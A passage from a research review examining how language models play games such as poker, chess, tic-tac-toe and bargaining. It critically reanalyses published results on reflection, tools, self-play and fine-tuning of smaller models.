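One comparison does suggest that the amount of reasoning matters. In an earlier ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level overall (247 and 243 points). Opus 5 won their matches in every board game except chess, and in the games it won, it wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol won at poker and bargaining, where it wrote more than twice as many as Opus 5. Plomecka and colleagues did not vary either model's reasoning effort, so it is also possible that each model reasons at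 greater length in games it is better trained for.

### Bargaining and the trouble with counting wins

Bargaining fits less well into a tournament because both players can gain. In Game Arena's version, two players divide a set of items that they value differently, and neither knows the other's values. They exchange proposals and messages, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The unified ranking records each match as a win, a draw or a loss, so it does not show how much the two gained together.

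GTBench's relative advantage uses the actual rewards but has a similar problem. Suppose two negotiators, Ann and Ben, each play ten matches against the same opponent, with 10 points to divide in each.

| | Agreements | Player's total | Opponent's total | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann demands 8 points** | 1 of 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.60 |
| **Ben offers an equal split** | 10 of 10 | 50 | 50 | 0.00 |

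Ann has the better relative advantage, though Ben earns more than six times as many points. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each have a relative advantage of zero whether both always cooperate or both always defect. A prompt that made a model cooperate more could therefore raise its payoff without changing its relative advantage.

In GTBench, Duan and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Mistral had trouble reaching agreements because they kept negotiating for improvements, while Llama-2-70B and CodeLlama-34B sometimes accepted unfair divisions. Both failures reduce a player's points, but only accepting an unfair division clearly lowers its relative advantage.

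Ratings based on wins can also make a small model look more sophisticated than it is. *LLMsPark* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ranked models, mostly from 2023, in several games. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Phoenix-Inst-Chat-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, had a rating of 1237, while GPT-4 had 1062. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model was better at assessing risk and predicting its opponent, but a player that always defects never scores less than its partner, and always defecting requires no prediction. When the game lasted several rounds, GPT-4 had 1286 points and the smaller model had 858.

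## Experiments that add reflection, memory or tools during play

During play, a program can give a language model notes from its earlier games, or a tool such as a calculator or a solver. Both add information the model did not have, so a better result may come from the notes or the tool even if the model reasons no better.

### Correcting a mistake without outside help

Reflection prompting relies on the model to work out what went wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could do this without help. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, up to twice. In a separate condition, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process once the model was right. The table gives accuracy in percent on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice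 commonsense questions.

| Model | Test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | With the correctness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Commonsense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | Commonsense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | Mathematics | 62.0 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B | Commonsense | 64.0 | 36.5 | not tested |

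Unaided reviews lowered accuracy in every row. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The correctness check prevented this damage and gave the model extra attempts at the questions it had missed. After a wrong first answer to a question with five options, two different random guesses among the remaining four will include the right answer half the time. Guessing would thus have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the commonsense questions from 75.8 to about 88 percent, almost as high as reflection did.

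The main difficulty seems to be finding the error. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models can fix a mistake when told where it is. The research review in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) says that models could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases.

These results are from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length and check intermediate results. Later game-playing agents use the result of the game, replay lost positions or consult a solver rather than relying on reviewing their play unaided.

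### How little a game result reveals

A game result is outside feedback, since the rules determine who won. But it arrives only at the end and reflects all the moves together. After a loss, a player may also face a different position or an opponent who has changed strategy, unlike a puzzle solver, who can retry the same puzzle.

Chance weakens the signal further. Suppose a player wins 60 percent of games against an opponent with one opening and 50 percent with another. A player who looks only at results needs about 200 games with each opening to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. If the opponent adapts in the meantime, the early games become misleading.

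A written critique could be much faster, because a player who understands the game may recognise a blunder after seeing it once. This speed is the main attraction of reflection in games, but reflection requires the ability to locate errors, which the models of 2023 lacked.

### REAPER: learning tic-tac-toe from experience

Rada and Lisý designed an agent called REAPER to judge each move separately. They started from Memento, an agent that stores completed tasks and retrieves similar ones later. In Memento, a planner either answers or divides the task into parts for an executor to carry out. Their direct adaptation of Memento stored every move with the final result of its game.

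They then built a more reliable version to use as a baseline. This version made the planner and executor exchange messages in a fixed format, removed duplicate memories and retrieved a balance of successes and failures. Like the direct adaptation, it labelled all the moves in a lost game as bad. A sound opening that appeared in both drawn and lost games could therefore enter the memory with both labels.

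REAPER adds a reflection step after each game. The model reviews the whole game and judges whether each move was sound when the agent played it and whether it helped or hurt the result, so a sound move from a lost game can become an example to follow. At regular intervals, the model condenses these judgments into about twenty general rules, which the planner receives before every move.

In the test, GPT-5 nano played tic-tac-toe at medium reasoning effort against a perfect opponent, so a draw was the best possible result. In each of ten runs, the agent went through five cycles of 20 learning games and 50 test games. It could not add to its memory during the test games.

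| Agent | Draws in the final test |
|---|---|
| Direct adaptation of Memento | 0% |
| Engineered baseline | 81.8% |
| Baseline with reflection on each move | 82.6% |
| Baseline with reflection and rules | 86.8% |

The jump from 0 to 81.8 percent did not involve reflection. Most games with the direct adaptation ended because the agent gave an invalid move or the program could not read its output. If the experiment had compared only the first and last rows, reflection would have appeared to cause a gain that came mainly from better formatting.

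Reflection alone added 0.8 percentage points, or 4 draws in the 500 final test games, well within the range of chance. Reflection and rules together added 5 points over the baseline. Rada and Lisý report a p-value of 0.018 for that gain and 0.039 for the gain from adding rules to reflection. Both come from one-sided tests, which consider only improvements. The usual two-sided tests would give about 0.036 and 0.078, so the evidence that adding the rules helped is weaker than it looks. The model derived the rules from its reflections, and the experiment did not test rules without reflection.

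Reflection may have added so little partly because this opponent makes credit assignment unusually easy. A perfect opponent punishes every losing mistake, so a draw means that all the agent's moves were sound. A loss on the board contains exactly one decisive mistake, the move that turned a drawn position into a lost one. Against a weaker opponent, the result is less reliable evidence of the quality of the moves, so judging each move could help more if the model judged well.

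Memory and planning seem to have helped more than reflection. The share of optimal moves rose from 84.3 percent for GPT-5 nano alone to 95.9 percent for the agent with reflection, and to 97.0 percent for the agent with both reflection and rules. The baseline drew almost as many games as the agent with reflection, so most of the improvement probably came from the memory and planning they share.

REAPER also wrote fewer tokens per move than either the baseline or GPT-5 nano alone, so it did not improve by reasoning for longer. However, this comparison counts only the model's output in the test games, and leaves out the tokens used to write the reflections and to read a longer prompt.

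Tic-tac-toe also suits a memory of past positions because the same ones keep coming up. When the current position was in memory, a search using the raw board found it almost every time. Rada and Lisý also tried searching with a written description of the board, but results got worse because the model described identical positions in different ways. In chess or poker, exact matches would soon become rare, and the agent would depend much more on its general rules. The experiment used one model in one small game, so it can't show whether the rules would be good enough for those games, or whether a smaller model could write them.

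### Thoughts and reflection in card games

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Pro*, compared several prompting methods in blackjack and four-player Texas Hold'em poker. These included a plain prompt, which is the closest equivalent to direct prompting, as well as ReAct, Reflexion and their own agent, also called Agent-Pro. Agent-Pro writes down its beliefs about its hand and its opponents before it acts. After a loss, it examines these beliefs and writes new instructions for itself.

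In blackjack, a player takes cards to get closer to 21 than the dealer, but loses by going over. The table shows the percentage of 900 games that each agent won.

| Model | Plain prompt | ReAct | Reflexion | Agent-Pro without learning | Agent-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 0.3 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.5 | 30.9 | 32.3 | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.9 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 37.4 | 38.2 |
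| GPT-4 | 34.0 | 40.9 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 40.4 |

ReAct improved on the plain prompt in all four models, most of all in Qwen-72B. But a win rate of 0.5 percent is too low to be ordinary weak play. The dealer goes over 21 in more than a quarter of hands under standard rules, so a player who never took a card would win at least that often. With the plain prompt, the two open models must have taken cards until they lost or failed to give usable moves, and ReAct corrected much of this failure.

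Reflexion added at most 1.4 points to ReAct. The last two columns isolate the effect of Agent-Pro's reflection, because in blackjack it learned only by writing instructions after 50 lost games. Llama-2-70B, the weakest model, had the most room to improve and gained 15.1 points. Qwen-72B gained 2.1 and GPT-3.5 gained 0.8, while GPT-4 lost 0.2. One of the instructions was, in essence, to avoid risks with a reasonably good hand, which can greatly help a player who takes far too many cards. Even with its gain, Llama-2-70B won less often than a player who never took a card would have.

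The results were different in Texas Hold'em. The other three players were GPT-3.5 and two programs trained with conventional reinforcement learning. The table shows the average chips won or lost per game.

| Method | Llama-2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | −2.2 | −1.1 | +1.4 |
| ReAct | −2.0 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Reflexion | −2.6 | −1.5 | +1.2 |
| Agent-Pro without learning | −1.8 | −0.1 | +2.7 |
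| Agent-Pro | −1.4 | +1.2 | +4.3 |

With all three models, ReAct again beat the plain prompt, but Reflexion did worse than it. Learning improved Agent-Pro's result by 0.4 chips with Llama-2-70B, 1.3 with GPT-3.5 and 1.6 with GPT-4. Llama-2-70B, the weakest model, gained least in this game. It learned to fold early, which limits losses but wins little.

In Hold'em, however, Agent-Pro's learning involved much more than reflection. After writing new instructions, the agent replayed the same hand against the same opponents and kept the instructions only if its score improved. It then tried them on new hands and searched among alternative versions. The comparison without learning removes all these steps together, so it can't show how much reflection contributed. Players at a real table also couldn't replay a lost hand. The agent learned against the same three opponents it faced in the final test,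 so some of its instructions may have worked only against them.

The content of the reflections also mattered. When GPT-4 reviewed only its actions, without the beliefs it had written during play, its average fell from 4.3 to 2.5 chips and its instructions became vague and wordy. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a grid world with no opponent. After GPT-4o failed to pick up a key, Reflexion produced advice about "better spatial awareness", and such notes did not improve its results. The paper's own method, which had GPT-4o write directions to other objects it had seen along the way, raised its average reward by 80 percent over ReAct. In a question-answering task, though, Reflexion was the most accurate method.

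### StarCraft II and the number of attempts

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies. A game can last 20 minutes and require more than 700 responses from the model, so finding the decisive mistake is far harder than in tic-tac-toe. In *Reflection of Episodes*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 advice based on expert experience. After each game, a program selected key moments, mainly when the game entered a new phase, and the model used these moments to rewrite the advice.

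| Difficulty of the built-in opponent | Earlier method | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 21 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Very hard | 0 of 12 | 2 of 10 |
| Elite | not reported | 0 of 6 |

Xu and colleagues counted a test with reflection as a victory if the agent won any of up to five consecutive games. The earlier method's results appear to be for single games, and if so, the extra attempts can explain the whole difference. A player who wins half of all games will win at least one of five about 97 percent of the time, even without learning anything. Winning 2 of 10 such tests at the "very hard" level corresponds to winning about 4 percent of single games, and a player with that win rate is more likely than not to lose 12 games in a row.

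The ablation compares the number of units over the course of a game with and without reflection but gives no win rates, so it does not show whether reflection leads to more wins. A fair comparison would give the earlier method five attempts too, with the expert advice unchanged between games.

### Keeping or removing earlier thoughts

Agent-Pro's comparisons suggest that writing thoughts during play helps at cards. *Reason to Play* (2026) tests whether access to earlier reasoning helps in simple video games, by removing that reasoning from a model's context while keeping its past observations and actions. With the reasoning left in, several models solved more than 80 percent of the levels in two of the games. Without it, no model exceeded 50 percent in any game, and the models solved between 13 and 31 percent of levels.

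*Reason to Play* concludes that explicit reasoning is critical for learning a game during play. More precisely, the experiment shows the value of keeping earlier reasoning, because a reasoning model may still think before its next move when that reasoning has been deleted. Without that reasoning, a model that had worked out what an unfamiliar object does would have to work it out again on every turn. Programs that delete old reasoning to save space may therefore weaken a model's play considerably.

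Thinking has another drawback in real-time games, where the action continues while the model writes. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports tests of a model trained to play many video games, using different amounts of thinking. Thinking at every step clearly helped in 2048, a number puzzle that waits for the player, but hurt in Doom, a real-time shooting game.

### Whether the model or the tool supplies the strategy

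A tool can provide anything from simple arithmetic to a complete strategy. In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined a solver with opponent modelling and reflection, then removed each part in turn. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash with its thinking mode off, playing Leduc Hold'em (poker with a six-card deck), Liar's Dice (players bid on hidden dice and challenge each other's bids) and Goofspiel (players bid numbered cards for prizes).

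Before each move, SAGE shows the model how often an approximate equilibrium strategy would choose each action. A statistical routine estimates the opponent's style from past games. In a final reflection step, the model reviews similar earlier situations and writes down possibilities it may have overlooked. The table gives average payoffs per game over 360 games against six types of opponent.

| | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
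|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| Equilibrium strategy alone | 0.914 | 0.367 | 1.081 |
| Full SAGE | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |
| Loss from removing the equilibrium strategy | 0.311 | 0.222 | 0.328 |
| Loss from removing the opponent estimate | 0.125 | 0.061 | 0.969 |
| Loss from removing reflection | 0.033 | 0.078 | 0.272 |

Reflection contributed least in Leduc Hold'em and Goofspiel, and slightly more than the opponent estimate in Liar's Dice. In Leduc Hold'em, it added 0.033 chips per game, or 12 chips over all 360 games, which is less than a player can win in one large hand. Both this gain and the loss in Liar's Dice are small enough to be chance.

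In Leduc Hold'em, when Chen and colleagues replaced the solver's near-equilibrium strategy with a poorly trained one, the payoff fell to 0.825. It was about the same, 0.828, when they removed the strategy altogether. The gain therefore came from the solver's calculations, not from merely having a suggestion.

The model did help, since full SAGE earned more than the equilibrium strategy alone in every game. SAGE could depart from that strategy when the opponent's estimated style suggested a better reply. But the test used the same six styles that the statistical routine could recognise, and an unfamiliar opponent would be harder to identify.

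The same tests included Agent-Pro, now running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. It earned more than the plain prompt in Liar's Dice and Goofspiel but less in Leduc Hold'em (0.478 against 0.778). Its earlier success in poker evidently did not carry over to every model and version of the game.

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to call a solver that returns the recommended action itself, and to explain its moves using the solver's results. The table compares this agent, ToolPoker, with models that played without a solver. The figures are chips won or lost over 100 games, averaged over four conventional opponents.

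| Player | Leduc Hold'em | Limit Texas Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −135.5 | −205.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −73.0 | −121.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9.1 | −44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on poker without a solver to call | −40.5 | −77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ToolPoker | +6.8 | +45.0 |

Without tools, larger models in this family lost much less. With the solver, the 7-billion-parameter model outperformed one ten times its size. The solver supplied the strategy, and the model slightly weakened it. ToolPoker lost a few chips to the solver's own strategy because it sometimes called the solver incorrectly. But the model also turned the solver's results into readable explanations, which may help someone learning poker.

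Dai and colleagues also had a language model grade the written reasoning from 0 to 2. In Leduc Hold'em, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.53 for acting consistently with its reasoning but only 0.18 for getting the facts right. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 1.78 and 1.23 on the same measures. The small model's main problem was therefore misjudging facts such as the strength of its hand, which a calculator could compute without choosing the move. Giving both models only such a calculator would show how much of the difference in their play comes from these errors.

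Tools can also restrict a model's choices without making the final decision. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) had human experts write detailed poker rules. A program selected the rules that applied to the current situation and limited the model to reasonable actions. Neither the rules nor the models played well alone, but together they competed with systems that had required millions of hours of computation. The experts supplied much of the strategy, but the model's choices among the remaining actions must also have mattered.

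Some programs block harmful actions as well as illegal ones, so they can prevent a mistake even when the model ignores a written warning. *MetaAct* (2026) tested such checks in ScienceWorld, a set of science tasks with no opponent. An ordinary ReAct agent solved 3 of 60 tasks, as did one with the ReflAct prompt. An agent with executable rules that blocked a common irreversible mistake solved 18, although the best competing agent solved 16.

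Only SAGE's tests varied model size while keeping the additions the same. Chen and colleagues ran it on five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and it beat the plain prompt at every size. The benefit seemed to grow with size in Leduc Hold'em but showed no clear trend in the other two games. Even the smallest model did better with the full set of additions, but the researchers did not remove each part separately at every size, so the results don't show whether reflection helped that model.

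## Experiments that train smaller models to reason in games

If a small model still plays badly with prompts, notes and tools, it may have too few parameters for the game, or its training may never have taught it the necessary skills. Further training helps separate these explanations because it changes the model's parameters without adding any. If the model then improves a lot, its size was not what held it back. If it doesn't improve, the result is harder to interpret, since the training may have been inadequate.

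### Knowing the right action and taking it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Most of their tests were bandit problems, in which a player chooses among, say, 10 buttons that each give random rewards around their own unknown average. The player has only 50 presses to divide between finding good buttons and using them. There is no opponent, so this tests a skill that many games require, not strategic play itself.

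A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, scores each button by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average reward so far. In the version that Schmied and colleagues used for training examples, the bonus for a button pressed n times is √(1/n). A button that averaged 0.9 over four presses scores 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. A button that gave 0.5 on its only press scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the rule picks the second button. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

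The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in its reasoning 87 percent of the time. When it did, it pressed that button in only 21 percent of cases. In 58 percent (64 percent according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

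Under these definitions, once a player has tried every button, the best tried button is also the best overall, so pressing it counts as correct. All these greedy errors must therefore have happened while at least one button was still untried. The model mostly failed to follow the part of the rule that says to try every button once. When a program made it do that first, Gemma 2 27B came close to the UCB rule's results without any training.

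*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test of Qwen2.5-7B with three options. The model's reasoning was correct in 13.7 percent of steps, and it acted on correct reasoning 41.6 percent of the time. Training it as an agent that reads research papers raised these figures to 16.5 and 50.3 percent. Both scores for correct reasoning are below the one third expected from guessing among three options, so the model probably often failed to write a usable calculation.

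Chain-of-thought prompting made all three Gemma models explore more. The table shows roughly how many of 10 buttons each model had tried after 50 presses.

| Gemma 2 model | Direct prompting | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2.5 | 4 |
| 9 billion | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 27 billion | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The prompt helped even the smallest model. The benefit was larger at 9 billion parameters than at 2 billion, but no larger at 27 billion.

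### Rewarding a model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the two smaller models. Each model wrote its own short chain of thought before choosing a button, with no examples of good reasoning to copy. Both models earned more after training, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried about one more button in ten. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share tried from 50 to 70 percent. The 87 percent figure comes from the 27-billion-parameter model, so these results don't directly show how training changes the gap between that model's reasoning and actions.

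Written reasoning was important for this kind of learning, in which the model had to discover a strategy itself. When the 2-billion-parameter model trained without it, it barely reached the level it had already shown with a chain-of-thought prompt and no training. When it could write 512 tokens per decision instead of 256, it matched the trained 9-billion-parameter model. The researchers also fine-tuned the small model to copy 1.6 million expert decisions made by the UCB rule, and it then did about as well as the rule with or without written reasoning.

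The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model also learned tic-tac-toe. Its average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against an opponent that moved at random, and from −0.95 to 0 against Monte Carlo tree search, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. An average of 0.15 means that the share of games won exceeded the share lost by 15 percentage points, though Schmied and colleagues interpret it as winning 15 percent of games. When both players move at random, the one who goes first averages about 0.30. If Gemma went first, as it does in the published example, it played worse than random before training.

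Schmied and colleagues describe the search program as optimal, so an average of 0 against it means the model drew every game, which is the best possible result. However, the model needed a list of legal moves to play this well, and it had trained against the same kinds of opponent it faced in the test.

### Self-play with SPIRAL

A model that trains against a fixed opponent may learn only to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, applied this to Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Their training repeats five steps:

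1. The program selects tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker or a simple negotiation over resources.
2. The same model plays both sides. On each turn, it reads the state of the game and its role, then writes its reasoning and a move.
3. At the end, the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. There is no reward for individual moves or for the reasoning.
4. The program subtracts the recent average result for that role in that game.
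5. It adjusts the parameters to make the text behind above-average results more likely and the text behind below-average results less likely. The updated model then plays itself again.

The fourth step corrects for unequal roles. The program keeps a running average b of the results for each role. After a game with result R, it updates b to 0.95b + 0.05R and uses R − b as the training signal. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 and the second −0.3. A win then counts as about 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, whose role is harder. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 35 to 12 percent.

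The table shows win rates in percent against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen was not trained with SPIRAL. SPIRAL's training did not include the last three games.

| Game | Base model | After SPIRAL | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5 | 53.9 | 48.5 |
| Negotiation | 15.6 | 33.2 | 46.2 |
| Snake | 7.8 | 31.6 | 25.2 |
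| Pig | 0.2 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6 | 84.0 | 75.5 |
| Average | 18.7 | 59.5 | 57.6 |

The average more than tripled, but from a very low starting point. Random moves did better than the base model in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, winning 24.5 and 31.3 percent of games. The dice game Pig alone accounts for about 17 of the 41 points gained. The base model won only 0.2 percent of its Pig games, which suggests that it could hardly make a valid move, so much of the improvement was probably learning to make valid moves. The instruction-tuned version is a fairer comparison. SPIRAL beat it in five of the six games, including all three unfamiliar ones, but by only 2 points on average.

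Models that trained against fixed opponents gained less. One that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from losing every game to winning 62.5 percent, but its results on other tasks levelled off. The self-play model won between 50 and 52 percent of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this steady rate as a sign that the games stayed challenging as the model improved. A model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its earlier self, so the improvement against outside opponents is stronger evidence of learning.

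### Whether game training carries over

SPIRAL also improved results on questions unrelated to games. Average accuracy on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. Fine-tuning the same model on 25,000 games won by Qwen3-32B raised it to only 39.7 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to reasoning patterns such as working through cases separately and calculating expected values.

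Models with more previous training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason improved by 1.4. The base model's large gain may therefore come mostly from learning to write out its reasoning, which other kinds of training also teach.

A larger experiment supports this interpretation. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new zero-sum games. They checked that the code matched the rules and ended up with 29 families of games. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself raised its average score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5 percent. Self-play then raised the average to 64.9 percent.

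With the same amount of training text, the three SPIRAL games gave 60.6 percent, and non-game examples from the same teacher gave 60.8. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning thus explains about 15 of the 17 points gained in the first stage, and using games instead of other problems adds less than 2. *Stratagem* (2026) also warns that rewarding only the final result can teach rules specific to one game, such as "King beats Queen", that are useless elsewhere.

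### Where small models levelled off at chess

Chess requires far more knowledge than the small games in SPIRAL. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* that reinforcement learning alone did not provide this knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. The prompt listed the legal moves and asked for reasoning. In one version, the model received a reward only for choosing the best move. In the other, the reward was a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the model's move.

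Rewarding only the best move failed completely with two of the three models. The graded reward worked better, but all three models levelled off at solving 25 to 30 percent of the puzzles. They also did better with graded rewards than with supervised training on the best moves alone. Hwang and colleagues see this as evidence for the value of reasoning, but the graded reward also gave the models information about every move they tried, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

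They concluded that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 made the models' explanations more thorough but did not raise the ceiling on their performance. Similarly, distillation had not consistently deepened Llama-3.1-8B's play in Jia and colleagues' matrix games. Before training, none of the models could write down a chess position correctly after one to five further moves, though this test is strict because a single wrong character makes the answer wrong. Stronger evidence comes from a simpler test, in which the instruction-tuned versions had to pick the better of two moves. They were right 52 to 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

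### A small network that plays without writing

The network that supplied these rewards has only 270 million parameters and comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). It is a transformer, the same type of network as a language model, but it takes chess positions as input and produces no text. It predicts the chance of winning for each legal move, and a program then plays the move with the highest prediction.

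Hwang and colleagues' results are directly comparable with those of Ruoss and colleagues because both used the same 10,000 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct.

| System | Parameters | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Language models after reinforcement learning | 3 to 8 billion | 25–30% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | not public | 66.5% |
| Smallest chess network | 9 million | 88.9% |
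| Largest chess network | 270 million | 95.4% |

The smallest chess network solved about three times as many puzzles as language models with hundreds of times more parameters. The largest chess network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an ordinary language model, also did far better than the three trained models, though it had the advantage of being given all the earlier moves.

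Ruoss and colleagues used far more training data than Hwang and colleagues. They used the chess program Stockfish to evaluate 15.3 billion moves, which would take a single processor about 24 years. Based on the settings Hwang and colleagues published, one of their training runs graded about 150,000 moves, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many. Ruoss and colleagues' network needed no written reasoning because Stockfish had already searched ahead when it evaluated the moves, and training compressed the results into the network's parameters.

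*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a 15-layer network from the Leela Chess Zero project that also plays at grandmaster level without searching. It learned from self-play combined with tree search. Both networks show that a small model can play one game very well, but neither can read the rules of another game and play it, so they leave open whether a small model can play many games well from written instructions.

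### Teaching chess to a 4-billion-parameter language model

If missing knowledge caused the ceiling in the chess experiment, teaching that knowledge first should raise it. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Qwen3-4B. Stockfish found the best line of play for each of about 40,000 puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash was given each solution and wrote a short explanation as if it were finding the line itself. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on these explanations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on other puzzles.

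The share of puzzles in which the model found the correct first move rose from near zero to 40.9 percent after fine-tuning and 48.1 percent after reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.8 percent without seeing the solutions, and GPT-5 scored 76.7 percent. The small model wrote an average of 178 tokens per puzzle, compared with more than 12,000 for GPT-5. An 8-billion-parameter version, twice the size, scored 42.2 percent after fine-tuning, only 1.3 points higher than the smaller model at the same stage.

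This supports the explanation based on knowledge, because reinforcement learning worked once the model could solve some puzzles. The percentages are not comparable with those of Hwang and colleagues, who required the whole solution, not just the first move. Puzzle solvers also know that there is a winning idea to find, which players in a real game do not. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had language models play each other and reported that a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B approached the performance of much larger reasoning models.

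*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compared ways of preparing a 7-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it to predict the best move led to the strongest play, but its explanations contradicted the moves it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves gave comparable strength and explanations that matched its moves. Gemma's reasoning was better than its actions in the bandit test, but here the moves could be better than the reasoning, so good play after training does not prove that the chain of thought produced it.

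### A small adviser for a larger model

*EPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B to suggest a strategy before each turn, while a larger model with fixed parameters wrote the dialogue. The study tested the pair in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations in which each participant has a private goal. GPT-4o rated how far each participant achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. By default, both participants received Llama-3-8B's suggestions. The table shows the results on the hardest scenarios.

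| Method | GPT-4o talking | Llama-3.1-70B talking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.27 | 4.98 |
| ReAct | 6.39 | 5.09 |
| Untrained Llama-3-8B as adviser | 6.50 | 5.88 |
| GPT-4o as adviser | 6.73 | 6.45 |
| Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning | 6.76 | 6.96 |
| Llama-3-8B after reinforcement learning and self-play | 7.78 | 7.48 |

ReAct improved little on the plain prompt. The 8-billion-parameter adviser was less useful than GPT-4o before training and clearly more useful afterwards. However, GPT-4o also chose which of the adviser's strategies to reward during training, so the adviser may partly have learned to produce strategies that GPT-4o rates highly. GPT-4o also assigned the benchmark's overall score, which rose only from 3.42 to 3.58 when GPT-4o produced the dialogue.

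The trained adviser raised the average most when both participants had it. When only one had it, that participant could achieve less than its partner, especially in competitive situations such as negotiations and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the partner exploited strategies it could infer from the conversation. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, by contrast, reasoning helped a player whose partners lacked it but hurt the group.

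Better plans from a trained adviser helped a small model but could not make up for its weakness in carrying them out. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, which have no opponent, the adviser raised Llama-3-8B's success on unfamiliar tasks from 3.0 percent with ReAct to 14.2 percent. GPT-4o reached 46.6 percent with an adviser trained the same way.

### Learning from records of observation, thought and action

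Fine-tuning had already turned ReAct from the worst method into the best for smaller PaLM models answering questions. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (Zhang, 2026) tried a related approach in a competition. In its BattleSnake game, each language model writes a program that controls a snake. In each of 15 rounds, the programs play 1,000 simulated games, then the models read the results and revise their code. The trained model, Qwen3 Coder 30B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

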